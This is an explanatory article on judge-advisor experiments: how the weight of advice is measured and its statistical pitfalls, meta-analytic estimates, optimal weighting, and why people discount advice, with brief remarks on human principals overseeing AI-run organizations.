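# Judge-Advisor Experiments: How Much Decision Makers Defer to Advice

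## How does a judge-advisor experiment measure deference?

A judge-advisor experiment is a laboratory procedure for measuring how far a person changes a decision after receiving advice. Psychologists have used it since the mid-1990s. The person who makes the decision is the judge, and the person, group or machine that offers an opinion is the advisor. The judge may take the advice, ignore it or use part of it, and only the judge's answer counts. Early studies used human advisors, later ones used statistical algorithms, and the most recent have used conversational AI systems.

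A photograph and a guess are enough to run one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, showed 202 people a picture of a person and asked them to guess the person's weight. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 lb, and gave a second answer. Take a judge who first says 150 lb and, on seeing the advice, answers 155 lb. The advice lay 13 lb above the first guess and the judge moved 5 lb towards it, which is 5/13 of the distance, or about 0.38. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice (WOA):

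WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The initial estimate is the judge's answer before seeing the advice. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it fully scores 1, and one who moves halfway toward it scores 0.5. WOA is the weight on the advice when the final answer is expressed as a weighted average of the initial estimate and the advice. For example, 155 is roughly 0.62 × 150 plus 0.38 × 163, so WOA is about 0.38.

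The experimenter controls almost everything in this setup. Logg and colleagues took their advice of 163 lb from the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, which was close to the person's actual weight of 164 lb. They told some judges that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Because both groups saw the same number, any difference in WOA between them had to come from the label, not the quality of the advice. Judges had a reason to be accurate because an accurate final answer entered them in a raffle for $10.

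Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the arrangement as the judge-advisor system. It separates the use of advice from the social give-and-take of a group that has to reach a joint answer. Rebholz (2023) credits the ratio to Harvey and Fischer, who in *Taking Advice* (1997) gave judges a low, medium or high level of training on a task, then stopped the feedback and made advice available.

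### When the answer is a choice

Many decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, are choices between options, so researchers can't measure how far a judge moves toward the advice. Instead, they ask for a choice, show the adviser's choice, ask again, and count how often the judge switches. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), a machine learning model advised people on decisions with two possible answers, and the researchers showed its advice only when it contradicted the judge's first decision. They had tried also showing advice that agreed with the judge to ten students, none of whom changed a decision that the advice confirmed. Showing only contradictory advice saves time, but judges who see any advice then know that the model disagrees with them.

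Counting how often judges change their choice after advice misses smaller effects. A judge who seriously considers switching but keeps the original option gets the same score as one who ignored the advice. Asking for confidence recovers some of this detail. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), the judge picks one of two intervals and states how likely that pick is to be right, such as 80 percent. A later change in that figure would show that the advice had an effect even if the choice stayed the same.

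Some experiments on algorithms skip revision and ask people whose judgment should count. Logg and colleagues also ran one of these, in which participants decided, before making any estimate, whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's answer or a human's. For some participants, the human was themselves. WOA doesn't apply in that case, since nobody can take advice from themselves. This kind of choice measures willingness to delegate, while WOA measures a change of mind. The two can differ because, as Logg and colleagues point out, people may endorse an adviser and still not act on the advice.

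### Agreement and deference

Asking for an initial estimate lets researchers distinguish deference, the change in a decision that the advice caused, from agreement that would have existed without it. Suppose two judges see advice of 163 lb and both answer 160. If one first estimated 160 and the other 130, the first has a WOA of 0 and the second has a WOA of 30/33, about 0.91. An experiment that skipped the initial estimate and recorded only how close the answers came to the advice could not tell these judges apart, because both finish 3 lb from it.

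In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people predicted New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. The researchers first recorded only the distance between each person's answer and the model's. A small distance could mean that someone had revised their prediction a lot or not at all, so the researchers later recruited 1,000 new participants and collected their initial predictions as well.

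In a pilot, each participant predicted an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised, and went on to the next apartment. Participants who were shown a very simple model with two visible coefficients ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) made initial predictions close to the model's before seeing its output. The researchers suspected that these participants had learned the formula in earlier rounds. WOA would have missed this influence because it counts only movement after the initial estimate. The final experiment therefore collected all twelve initial predictions before participants heard of the model.

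The same problem should arise wherever a person repeatedly consults one adviser. The person's initial estimate gradually stops being independent, so someone who has fully adopted the adviser's position scores as merely agreeing.

Asking for an initial estimate may also change the judge's final estimate. When the apartment researchers asked only for a final price, participants typed it with their own guess at the model's output on the screen. When the researchers measured WOA, participants saw their own first guess at the price instead. People who could see inside the model were worse at correcting one of its large mistakes in the first setup, but not in the second. The researchers conjectured that the displayed number worked partly as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. If so, writing down a first guess keeps the final estimate closer to it, and people who never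 write one down may defer more than the experiments suggest.

The formula also treats all the movement between the two answers as an effect of the advice, though some people would have changed their answer on a second look anyway. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) point out that comparing first and final forecasts in their own experiment shows whether people became more accurate but doesn't isolate the effect of the advice, which would require a condition without advice. The risk is probably greatest when the advice is an average of many guesses, as it was for the photograph, because a judge with a wild first guess would tend to move towards the middle, where the advice is, even without seeing it.

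Random assignment removes much of the distortion that second thoughts introduce into WOA. Two groups that see the same number under different labels should have the same second thoughts on average, so the difference between their WOAs can be reliable even where each WOA is not. Researchers can also randomize the recommendation itself and measure the pass-through, which is the share of the difference between recommendations that reaches people's final decisions.

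### Faults in the ratio

The division in the formula causes other problems. The table below shows the formula applied to five judges who all see the advice of 163 lb. The last column shows the values after the usual adjustment, in which the analyst sets those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

| Initial estimate | Final estimate | WOA | WOA after cutting to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 155 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
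| 150 | 145 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 162 | 165 | 3 | 1 |
| 162 | 160 | −2 | 0 |
| 163 | 165 | undefined | none |

The judge who started at 163 lb has no WOA because the denominator is zero. Analysts drop such cases, so an average WOA describes only people who initially disagreed with the adviser. The judges who started at 162 lb moved by 3 lb and 2 lb, less than the judges who started at 150 lb, but they have by far the most extreme scores because they began 1 lb from the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri warn that the ratio is unstable when this gap is small, and some analysts discard such rounds.

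Cutting WOA values off at 0 and 1 removes the extremes but hides people who moved away from the advice. The two judges who started at 150 have an average WOA of 0 before the cutoff and 0.19 after it, so the advice appears to have influenced them on average when it had no net effect. Recoding only the negative values biases the average upwards, while recoding values above 1 as 1 lowers it. The upward bias is usually small because most final estimates fall between the initial estimate and the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri recomputed their averages with and without the cutoff, and with several rules for discarding small gaps. Average WOA barely changed for advice under the two AI labels, at 0.38 or 0.39 for one and 0.41 for the other. For advice under a human label, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.45, and the cutoff lowered it slightly.

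A variant of the formula has a worse defect because it ignores the direction of the revision. The apartment researchers divided the absolute size of the revision by the absolute size of the gap, so the judge who went from 150 to 145, away from the advice, scores 0.38, the same as the judge who went to 155.

The way researchers average turns out to matter more than where they cut. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people forecast outcomes of municipal tasks, with advice under the label of an enterprise AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Averaging each person's ratios gave WOAs of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 for the three sources. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds for each source by least squares gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. Enterprise AI came last on one method and first on the other. (The gaps between the averaged ratios were small enough to be chance, and each source appeared with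 different scenarios in a fixed order, so neither ranking says much about the sources themselves.)

The least-squares weight is also an average of the individual ratios, but it counts each one in proportion to the square of the gap between the initial estimate and the advice. If a judge moves 2 in a round with a gap of 10 and 80 in a round with a gap of 100, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.8, and their plain average is 0.5. The least-squares weight is (10 × 2 + 100 × 80) / (10² + 100²), or about 0.79, because the second round counts 100 times as much as the first.

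So the higher least-squares figures imply that people in this experiment moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own forecast. Earlier work described in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found the opposite, with weight falling as distance grew. In the photograph task, Logg and colleagues found no relation between a judge's first guess and reliance on the advice. An average WOA therefore depends partly on how far the experimenter placed the advice from people's own opinions.

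Ratios of this kind are still the most common measure. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, argue that these simple ratios have several measurement problems and propose regression weights instead. Their model estimates how strongly advice influences final judgments and lets that influence vary across people and questions.

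Even a correctly computed average doesn't show how individuals respond. A mean of 0.38 could come from everyone moving 38 percent of the way toward the advice, or from 38 percent of people adopting it fully and the rest rejecting it. In the photograph task, the standard deviation of WOA was about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so responses varied a great deal.

### The typical study

In most of these experiments, the judge sits alone at a computer, interacts once with an anonymous, unseen adviser, and answers a question with a number, such as the distance between two cities or the count of coins in a jar. A meta-analysis published in 2022 pooled 129 independent samples with 17,296 participants, and the average weight of advice (WOA) was 0.39. The judge and adviser interacted by computer in 111 of the samples, in writing in 12, and face to face in only two. Fewer than one study in twenty looked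 at whether it matters that the judge can decline to see the advice. The meta-analysis excluded choices between qualitatively different options, which are a large part of what managers and officials decide.

The design is this narrow because its original purpose was to remove the social side of advice. This makes the measurements clean and comparable, but it leaves out advisers who argue back, build a reputation or return the following week with another proposal.

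Research on such advisers mostly uses other methods. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues sorted 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and found two distinct streams, laboratory experiments and observational field research in organizations. The field studies have real advisers and real consequences, but an observer can seldom know what an executive would have decided without the advice.

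In an AI-run organization, AI systems do most of the analysis, drafting and execution and propose decisions to a human principal, the person or body whose wishes the organization exists to carry out. The principal acts as the judge and the organization as the advisor. If the principal doesn't record a view before seeing each recommendation, no one can tell from a long run of approvals whether the organization is serving the principal's wishes or the principal has adopted the organization's.

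## How far do people move towards advice, and is that too little?

People in judge-advisor experiments move, on average, about two fifths of the way from their initial estimate to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found an average WOA of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the judge. If they are equally accurate, the judge moves too little but loses almost no accuracy as a result. If the adviser is much more accurate, the judge loses a lot.

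### Where the average comes from

Bailey and colleagues searched four databases in February 2020 and later asked researchers for unpublished data. They pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 samples in 53 articles. Each effect size is the average WOA in one condition of one experiment. Conditions from the same study share a laboratory, a task and sometimes participants, so the team did not treat the effect sizes as independent. They fitted a three-level model, which separates chance error in each average from differences among conditions within a study and differences among studies.

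Chance error accounted for only 0.16 percent of the variation. The rest reflects real differences, about half of them within studies and half between them. Together these differences have a variance of 0.027, or a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a new experiment could plausibly produce an average anywhere from 0.07 to 0.71. The interval around 0.39 is much narrower because it covers only the uncertainty about the average of past experiments. The samples in the meta-analysis spread about as widely as the range for a new experiment. The average was 0.11 among 35 German students who estimated calories, and 0.75 among 93 German children aged four or five who judged how much to feed animals.

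Researchers used to quote a lower number. Soll and Larrick wrote in 2009 that people adjust by about 30 percent of the distance, and Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range. Part of the gap may come from experimenters manipulating the advice. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio, in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, pooled 102 samples and found an average of 0.373, close to the figure of Bailey and colleagues, but the average was 0.305 in the 37 samples where the researchers had not manipulated the advice. Invented advice or an impressive label may draw people further than a stranger's honest guess would.

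The true average may also be lower than 0.39 because some studies are missing. Bailey and colleagues plotted each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average in such a plot, and a lopsided scatter suggests that some results were never published. Their plot was lopsided (p = 0.012 on Egger's test, which checks for this asymmetry). The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies would restore the balance, added eight on the low side. For advisers whom the experimenters described neutrally, the same correction lowered the average only from 0.38 to 0.36.

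I would not read much into the asymmetry.

Most of these experiments compare one condition with another, so a low average WOA gives an editor little reason to reject a paper. Small samples also differ from large ones in their tasks and participants, which can make the plot asymmetric even if no studies are missing. Still, researchers usually recode negative values as 0, which also raises the average, so 0.39 is more likely to be too high than too low.

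The claim that people give advice too little weight predates these pooled figures. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight judges gave advice in three studies, and how much people would pay for it in a fourth. They found that judges gave advice less weight than their own opinions, a pattern the paper calls egocentric discounting. In the first study, 25 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events, and Bailey and colleagues put the students' average WOA at 0.29.

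A WOA of 0.29 can be appropriate, because a judge who knows more than the adviser should move only a little. To call it discounting, researchers need to know how far the judge should have moved. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on advice-taking, notes that they often can't tell. It lists Yaniv and Kleinberger's work among the exceptions, where the right weight is known and judges gave the advice less than that.

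### The best weight on a piece of advice

Suppose that a judge and an adviser each estimate a quantity that has a true value. Neither is biased, so their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let J be the judge's error variance (the average of the squared errors) and A the adviser's. If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times the judge's error plus w times the adviser's error. When the two errors are independent, the average squared error of the final estimate is:

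mean squared error = (1 − w)² × J + w² × A

The first term shrinks as the judge moves towards the advice and the second grows. The total is smallest where the slope, −2(1 − w)J + 2wA, equals zero, which gives:

best w = J / (J + A)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same weight by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely, assuming normally distributed errors. The advice should get a weight of 0.75 if the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, and 0.5 if the two are equally accurate.

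Equal weighting works because errors in opposite directions cancel. The person in the photograph from the previous section weighed 164 lb. If the judge guesses 150 and the adviser 170, the average is 160, which is closer than either guess. If both guess too low, say 150 and 160, the average misses by 9 lb, halfway between their misses of 14 and 4. The error of the average is therefore never larger than the mean error of the two guesses, and it is often smaller.

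Even when judges vary in skill, the ideal weight on advice averages 0.5, as long as judges and advisers come from the same population. Some judges should give advice more weight than that and others less, but for every judge with a weaker adviser there is, on average, one with a stronger adviser. The comparison with 0.5 is therefore fairest when the adviser is just another participant. Such advisers are mostly the neutral ones, for whom the average weight was 0.38. The full pool also contains supposed experts and novices, so 0.5 is only a rough standard for the overall average of 0.39.

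### What the shortfall costs

If the judge's own mean squared error is 1 and the adviser is equally accurate, the best weight on the advice halves the error to 0.5. A judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.39 has an error of 0.61² + 0.39², or 0.524, and gets about 95 percent of the available improvement. Even at the older figure of 0.3, the error is 0.58. The table shows how this changes with the quality of the adviser.

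| Adviser's error variance (judge's = 1) | Best weight on the advice | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.39 | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.828 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 5% |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.423 | 69% |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.387 | 326% |

The excess error equals (w − best w)² × (J + A). Because it grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, a shortfall of 0.11 hardly matters, but one of 0.36 does. A judge who always gives advice a weight of 0.39 keeps at least 0.61², or 37 percent, of the original error, however good the adviser is. With the adviser in the third row, a judge who adopted all the advice in full would have an error of 0.333, less than a judge who moved 39 percent of the way.

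In the studies pooled by Bailey and colleagues, the average weight on advice rose to 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested high quality. But an adviser with a third of the judge's error variance should get a weight of 0.75, and at 0.48 the mean squared error would still be 39 percent above the minimum.

Having several advisers is much like having one very good adviser, because the average of eight independent, equally accurate opinions has an eighth of the error variance of a single opinion. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe earlier work in which judges gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. If that total were 0.39, the error variance would be about a third above the minimum with two advisers and three and a half times the minimum with eight.

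*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested how much accuracy people lose with advisers of different quality. The researchers showed 89 people a cloud of moving dots for half a second and asked which way the dots were heading. Participants marked a direction and stated how confident they were, then saw an artificial adviser's direction and confidence, and gave a final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, whose behavior the researchers based on that participant's own record. For example, one adviser matched the participant, and another was 20 percent more accurate. For every trial, the researchers calculated the best possible final answer from everything the participant had seen.

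Participants gave more weight to better advisers and generally became more accurate, but they fell well short of the best possible answers. The shortfall was especially large with the better advisers, as the table would predict. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate they and each adviser were, and the errors persisted, so they weren't due only to not knowing how good the advisers were. The experiments leave out reputation, motives and conversation, though, and participants were judging moving dots, which takes a second or two.

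### When the judge misjudges the adviser

Outside a laboratory, judges seldom know either error variance and must guess the ratio. Bednarik and Schultze calculate the effect of a wrong guess. If judge and adviser are equally accurate but the judge overrates their own accuracy threefold, the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the error is 0.625 instead of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a weight of 0.39 would be correct if the adviser's error variance were 1.56 times the judge's, which means typical errors about 25 percent larger. The average judge therefore acts as if other people were only somewhat worse at the task.

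Bednarik and Schultze show that ignoring advice beats averaging it with one's own estimate only if the adviser's error variance is more than three times one's own, and adopting the advice whole beats averaging only if that variance is less than a third of one's own. Between those limits, a judge who can't tell exactly who is more accurate should average the two estimates.

The formula changes if the judge's and adviser's errors are correlated. When the two tend to err in the same direction, their errors cancel less, and the weaker estimate adds little to the stronger one. If the adviser has a third of the judge's error variance and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. A principal who learns about a business mainly from the organization's own reports would probably come to share its errors. On grounds of accuracy alone, that principal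 should then adopt the organization's forecasts almost whole, because an opinion drawn from the same reports adds little independent information.

### One average, many kinds of judge

These losses in accuracy apply when every judge moves by the average amount. If ten judges with advisers as accurate as themselves each move 0.4 of the way to the advice, their mean squared error is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. If six ignore the advice and four adopt it fully, the average WOA is still 0.4, but every final answer is one person's unaided estimate, so the error stays at 1, as it would without advice.

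The spread of weights can therefore add more error than a low average. The formula for excess error adds the variance of the weights across judges to the squared shortfall of their average. In the photograph task, the standard deviation of WOA was about 0.36, a variance of 0.13. If judges with equally accurate advisers differed that much, the spread would add about 0.26 to the error, while an average of 0.39 instead of 0.5 adds only 0.024.

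This calculation assumes that the decision to decline or adopt advice is unrelated to who is right. A judge who could always pick the closer of two equally reliable estimates would do better than by averaging, with an error of about 0.36 if errors are normally distributed. But the judge would have to pick correctly about nine times in ten to match the average, unless the mistakes fell mainly on questions where the two estimates were about equally far off.

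People often choose one of the two estimates instead of combining them. Bednarik and Schultze report that in four experiments by Soll and Larrick, judges kept their own estimate or fully adopted the advice in close to half of cases, averaged the two in about 20 percent, and used some other weighting in the rest. The distribution of WOA values typically peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe a model that fits this pattern, the dual-hurdle model. It treats the response to advice as two steps. In the first, the judge declines, adopts or compromises, and the model estimates the probability of each response. Only if the judge compromises does the second step apply, in which the model estimates a weight strictly between 0 and 1. Each step has its own predictors, such as the distance between the advice and the initial estimate, so a researcher can see whether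 something changes how often people use advice or how much weight they give it once they do. The average WOA is then:

average WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among those who compromise

Two groups can have the same average WOA but respond to advice differently. In one invented group, 30 percent decline the advice, 10 percent adopt it and 60 percent compromise, giving it an average weight of 0.48. In another, 50 percent decline, 30 percent adopt and 20 percent compromise with an average weight of 0.45. Both groups have an average WOA of 0.39. In the first, the people who compromise give the advice nearly half the weight, so the low average comes almost entirely from those who decline. Himmelstein and Budescu argue that such refusals substantially lower the average in real data.

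They applied the model to three earlier sets of experiments. In one, people estimated distances between European capitals, and the researchers varied how far the advice was from the first guess. Judges gave little weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate, and according to the model, this was because they tended to decline it. A judge who ignores advice 10 km from their own answer has little to gain by moving, but gets a WOA of 0, the same as a judge who ignores advice 500 km away. Declining such advice didn't account for all of the discounting, because judges who compromised in that task also favored their own estimates. Himmelstein and Budescu call the first step low-effort and the second high-effort, but this is an interpretation, since WOA doesn't measure effort.

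The model can also show where a difference between groups comes from. Kausel and colleagues found that men took slightly less advice than women, and data from 40 studies suggested that this was because a larger share of men disregarded the advice completely. An average alone would have suggested that men in general were a little more reluctant to take advice. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of gender, but they could only compare samples with different proportions of women, which is a weaker test.

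*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026, is the largest application of the model so far. It covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response, and judges adopted advice whole relatively rarely. Studies and participants varied greatly, however, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. These results fit the earlier counts if most of the judges who chose one estimate outright chose their own.

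The difference between declining advice and compromising matters more to someone who oversees an organization than it does in the laboratory. A principal can approve half of a proposed budget increase but has to accept or reject a merger as a whole. If people usually respond to advice by compromising, we may learn little from experiments with numerical estimates about what the same people do when they can only accept or refuse.

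### Questions without a true value

The benchmark applies only to questions with a true value, such as a distance, a date or next year's sales. J and A measure distance from that value, so they can't be calculated for a recommendation to value leisure over income, and the argument that two estimates beat one doesn't apply to it either. Yet when the adviser's description was neutral, the judges in Bailey and colleagues' pool gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with one correct answer.

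Most recommendations that reach a principal mix forecasts with judgments about what matters. A proposal to close a factory contains a forecast of what the closure would save and a view of how much the savings matter compared with the jobs. An organization run by capable AI systems might forecast the savings far better than the principal could, so the principal could be right to give that forecast a weight near 1. Giving the same weight to the organization's view of how much the jobs matter would replace the principal's priorities with the organization's, without making the principal more accurate.

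## Why do people give their own first opinion extra weight?

Judges might favor their own estimates because they know how they reached them but can't see how the adviser reached the advice. They may also think they are better at the task than other people, stay close to the first number that came to mind, or be wary of advisers who could mislead them. All these explanations predict an average WOA below 0.5 between equally accurate people, so researchers can't use the average to tell them apart. To separate them, researchers have had to change what judges know, or what they believe about whose estimate is whose.

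### Reasons the judge can't see

The best-known explanation, from the psychologist Ilan Yaniv, is that people weigh each estimate by the evidence they can recall for it, and they can recall more for their own. A judge who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 knows what suggested that year, but may see only the number when an adviser guesses 1830. If people weigh estimates this way, they will favor their own even when both are equally accurate.

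If people favor their own opinion because they can recall evidence for it, judges who know more should discount advice more. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date fifteen historical events and then showed them randomly chosen estimates from an earlier group of students. The two groups were about equally accurate, with average errors of 56 and 50 years, but the average WOA was only 0.27. The more accurate half of the judges gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33.

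Another of Yaniv's experiments supports the explanation more directly. The computer created advice by adding years to each judge's own estimate or subtracting years from it, so that half of the advice pointed toward the true date and half pointed away from it. Judges didn't know which was which, but they gave more weight to the advice that pointed toward the truth. When the advice was about 43 years from their own answer, the more knowledgeable judges gave it a weight of 0.33 if it pointed the right way and 0.23 if it pointed the wrong way. Judges who simply clung to their own number would have given both the same weight. The more knowledgeable judges probably remembered something that made the better date look plausible.

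*Context of advice* describes a 2017 experiment in which judges had to think of reasons why the advice might be right or wrong. Those who looked for reasons in its favor discounted it less, and those who looked for reasons against it discounted it more. So the reasons people have in mind affect how much weight they give to advice.

### Swapped answers

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested whether people favor their own estimate because they know the reasons for it or because they believe it is theirs. They asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their own answers next to other people's and let them revise. On the sixth question, the researchers swapped the two answers. A participant who had answered 65 years was told they had said 76, while their real answer appeared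 as someone else's.

In all four experiments, participants favored the number they believed was theirs, even though their own reasons supported the number presented as advice. If people favor their own estimate because of the reasons behind it, these participants should have moved toward that number. In the first experiment, 23 percent said afterwards that they had noticed a swap, and the analysis covers the other 76 people.

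Participants could have made up new reasons for whatever answer they thought they had given. The researchers tested this in one experiment by putting people under time pressure, which should leave them less time to make up reasons. Participants favored their supposed answer just as much.

The result shows that people don't need reasons to favor an estimate. It is weaker evidence about decisions people have thought hard about, because someone who guesses a country's life expectancy with a slider may have few reasons to remember a few minutes later, whereas an executive who has spent a month on a plan has many more. Still, Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Soll and Mannes in which judges discounted advice just as much when they no longer had the information behind their first estimates.

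The swap also counts against the idea that people anchor on the first number they thought of, since the participant in the example first thought of 65 but favored 76. People may still anchor on the number that the screen presented as their starting point. However, Trouche and colleagues point out that anchors usually lose their effect quickly, and judges still discount advice after doing several other tasks in between.

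In an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries, judges combined forecasts from four advisers. One forecast was either the judge's own earlier forecast or someone else's, and the researchers independently varied whether they labeled it as the judge's own. By Trouche and colleagues' account, judges gave it extra weight if it was really theirs or if the label said it was. People therefore seem to recognize an opinion as their own from either its content or its label alone.

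### Believing oneself better than the adviser

Most drivers think they drive better than average. If judges likewise think they estimate better than average, it is consistent for them to give advice less weight, and their mistake is overrating their own ability. The swapped answers fit this explanation too, because people who trust their own judgment would favor any number they thought was theirs.

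Soll and Mannes asked judges to rate their own ability and the adviser's. Judges overrated themselves, but they gave advice even less weight than those ratings justified. Similarly, participants in a moving-dots experiment by Zonca and colleagues still combined the estimates poorly after learning how accurate everyone was. Overconfidence probably explains some of the discounting, but not all of it.

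Yaniv rejects the explanation that people favor their own opinions because they overrate themselves, since judges give more weight to good advice than to bad advice, and those who know less rely more on advice. I don't think these findings rule it out, because people can overrate themselves and still notice that some advisers are better than others.

He also argues, more convincingly, that commitment to a past answer can't explain the results. His judges typed their answers in private, earned money for accuracy and never had to justify themselves. The same argument implies that people may discount advice more outside the laboratory, where a manager may have announced a position before hearing the advice.

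### Why judges move at all

People who prefer their own opinion still take some advice on average. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer propose three motives for this. Even well-trained judges moved somewhat toward the advice of novices, which they attribute to a reluctance to reject help completely. Judges at every level of training took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, and the amount depended on the size of the difference, which suggests they were trying to be accurate. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

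Courtesy may not be needed to explain the small shift toward novices. *Context of advice* describes an experiment in which judges gave numbers labeled as the output of a random number generator about as much weight as advice from people not labeled as highly expert. Judges have no reason to be polite to a random number generator, so part of the shift is probably anchoring, the tendency to move toward any number one sees. Anchoring may therefore better explain why people use poor advice than why they neglect good advice.

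A judge may follow an adviser partly to share the blame while privately keeping the original view, so a high weight of advice (WOA) may not mean that the judge was persuaded.

### Advice that is close or far away

If judges test advice against their own opinion, the weight they give it should depend on how far it is from that opinion. Yaniv expected the weight to fall with distance because research on attitudes had found that people resist messages far from what they already believe. The table shows the average WOA in two experiments in which 48 and 76 people estimated the dates of historical events. "Far" advice differed from the judge's answer by about 94 years in the experiment with real estimates and about 72 years in the one with computed advice.

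| Source of the advice | Judges | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other students' estimates | More knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Other students' estimates | Less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computed from the judge's answer | More knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computed from the judge's answer | Less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

As the gap between the advice and the judge's own estimate grew, the weight on advice fell steadily among judges who knew more, but among those who knew less it fell only with the computed advice. Yaniv suggests that knowledgeable judges attribute a large gap to the adviser's error, while the others think they may be wrong themselves. Both reactions can be reasonable. A large gap means that someone has made a large mistake, and a judge who is usually close to the truth has good grounds to suspect the adviser.

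Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt argue in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* that three categories of distance are too few to show how distance affects the weight judges give advice. In six experiments that treated distance as continuous, they found that judges gave little weight to very close advice, more to advice at a moderate distance, and less again to distant advice. Very close advice received little weight mainly because judges often kept their first estimate, perhaps because they regarded it as the same as the advice.

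The experiments also test the theory behind Yaniv's prediction. Let d be the distance to the advice and s how far the judge moves, so WOA is s/d. In the theory from attitude research, s first rises with distance and then falls as the advice becomes too extreme to take seriously. A simple version is s = bd − cd², so WOA is b − cd, which declines linearly with distance. Judges may instead respond to distance as people respond to brightness or loudness, with each increase adding less than the one before. For example, if s = 2√d, a judge moves 10 units for advice 25 units away and 20 units for advice 100 units away, so the judge moves further even though WOA halves from 0.4 to 0.2.

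Schultze and colleagues found that judges moved further from their first answer as the advice grew more distant, though they covered a smaller share of the distance. This favors the second model. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also reports that weight of advice (WOA) follows a curve as distance grows, while the size of the shift rises steadily.

Advice close to judges' own estimates also made them more confident in their final answers, even when they hadn't changed their estimates. WOA doesn't measure this confidence, so someone whose adviser usually agrees could become more and more certain of a view while their WOA stayed at 0.

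*Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) reports a third pattern, in which distant advice got more weight than close advice. In the first experiment, 35 students in Tübingen estimated the calories in various dishes. The average WOA was 0.05 for advice about 31 calories away and 0.17 for advice about 242 calories away. This is compatible with a curve, because the distant advice was meant to fall in the middle range, where other researchers had found the most revision. But in two of the three experiments, the effect of distance reversed when the researchers kept outliers, the extreme ratios that are common when advice is so close.

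### Dropping the opinions that disagree most

Judges with several advisers must decide what to do when some of the advisers disagree. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) gave 170 students two, four or eight estimates of historical dates and compared their final answers with those produced by several simple rules.

Suppose a judge guesses 1820 and four advisers guess 1830, 1880, 1890 and 1900. The average of all five is 1864. A judge who drops the two opinions furthest from their own, 1890 and 1900, and averages the rest gets 1843. Yaniv and Milyavsky call this egocentric trimming. Trimming by consensus removes the highest and lowest of all five opinions, here 1900 and the judge's own 1820, and gives 1867.

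Egocentric trimming matched judges' answers best when they had four or eight advisers, but the median fitted slightly better when they had two. Judges also kept their first answer unchanged in about 39 percent of cases, although fewer than 5 percent of their first answers were correct. With eight advisers, egocentric trimming didn't describe judges significantly better than the rule of always keeping the first answer, so some of the apparent trimming may be judges ignoring the advice altogether.

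Advice still reduced the judges' errors by 27 to 33 percent. They would have done better by using the median or, when they had four or eight advisers, by discarding the opinions furthest from the consensus. So discarding outliers is a good idea, but the judges discarded the wrong ones.

In a second experiment, 75 people saw one opinion near their own first estimate and one far from it for each question. The best predictor of a person's final answers was their own first estimate for 71 percent of people, the nearby advice for 28 percent and the distant advice for 1 percent. Someone who asks several AI systems for a recommendation may likewise treat the one that agrees with them as confirmation and ignore the one they could have learned most from.

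### Is discounting sensible?

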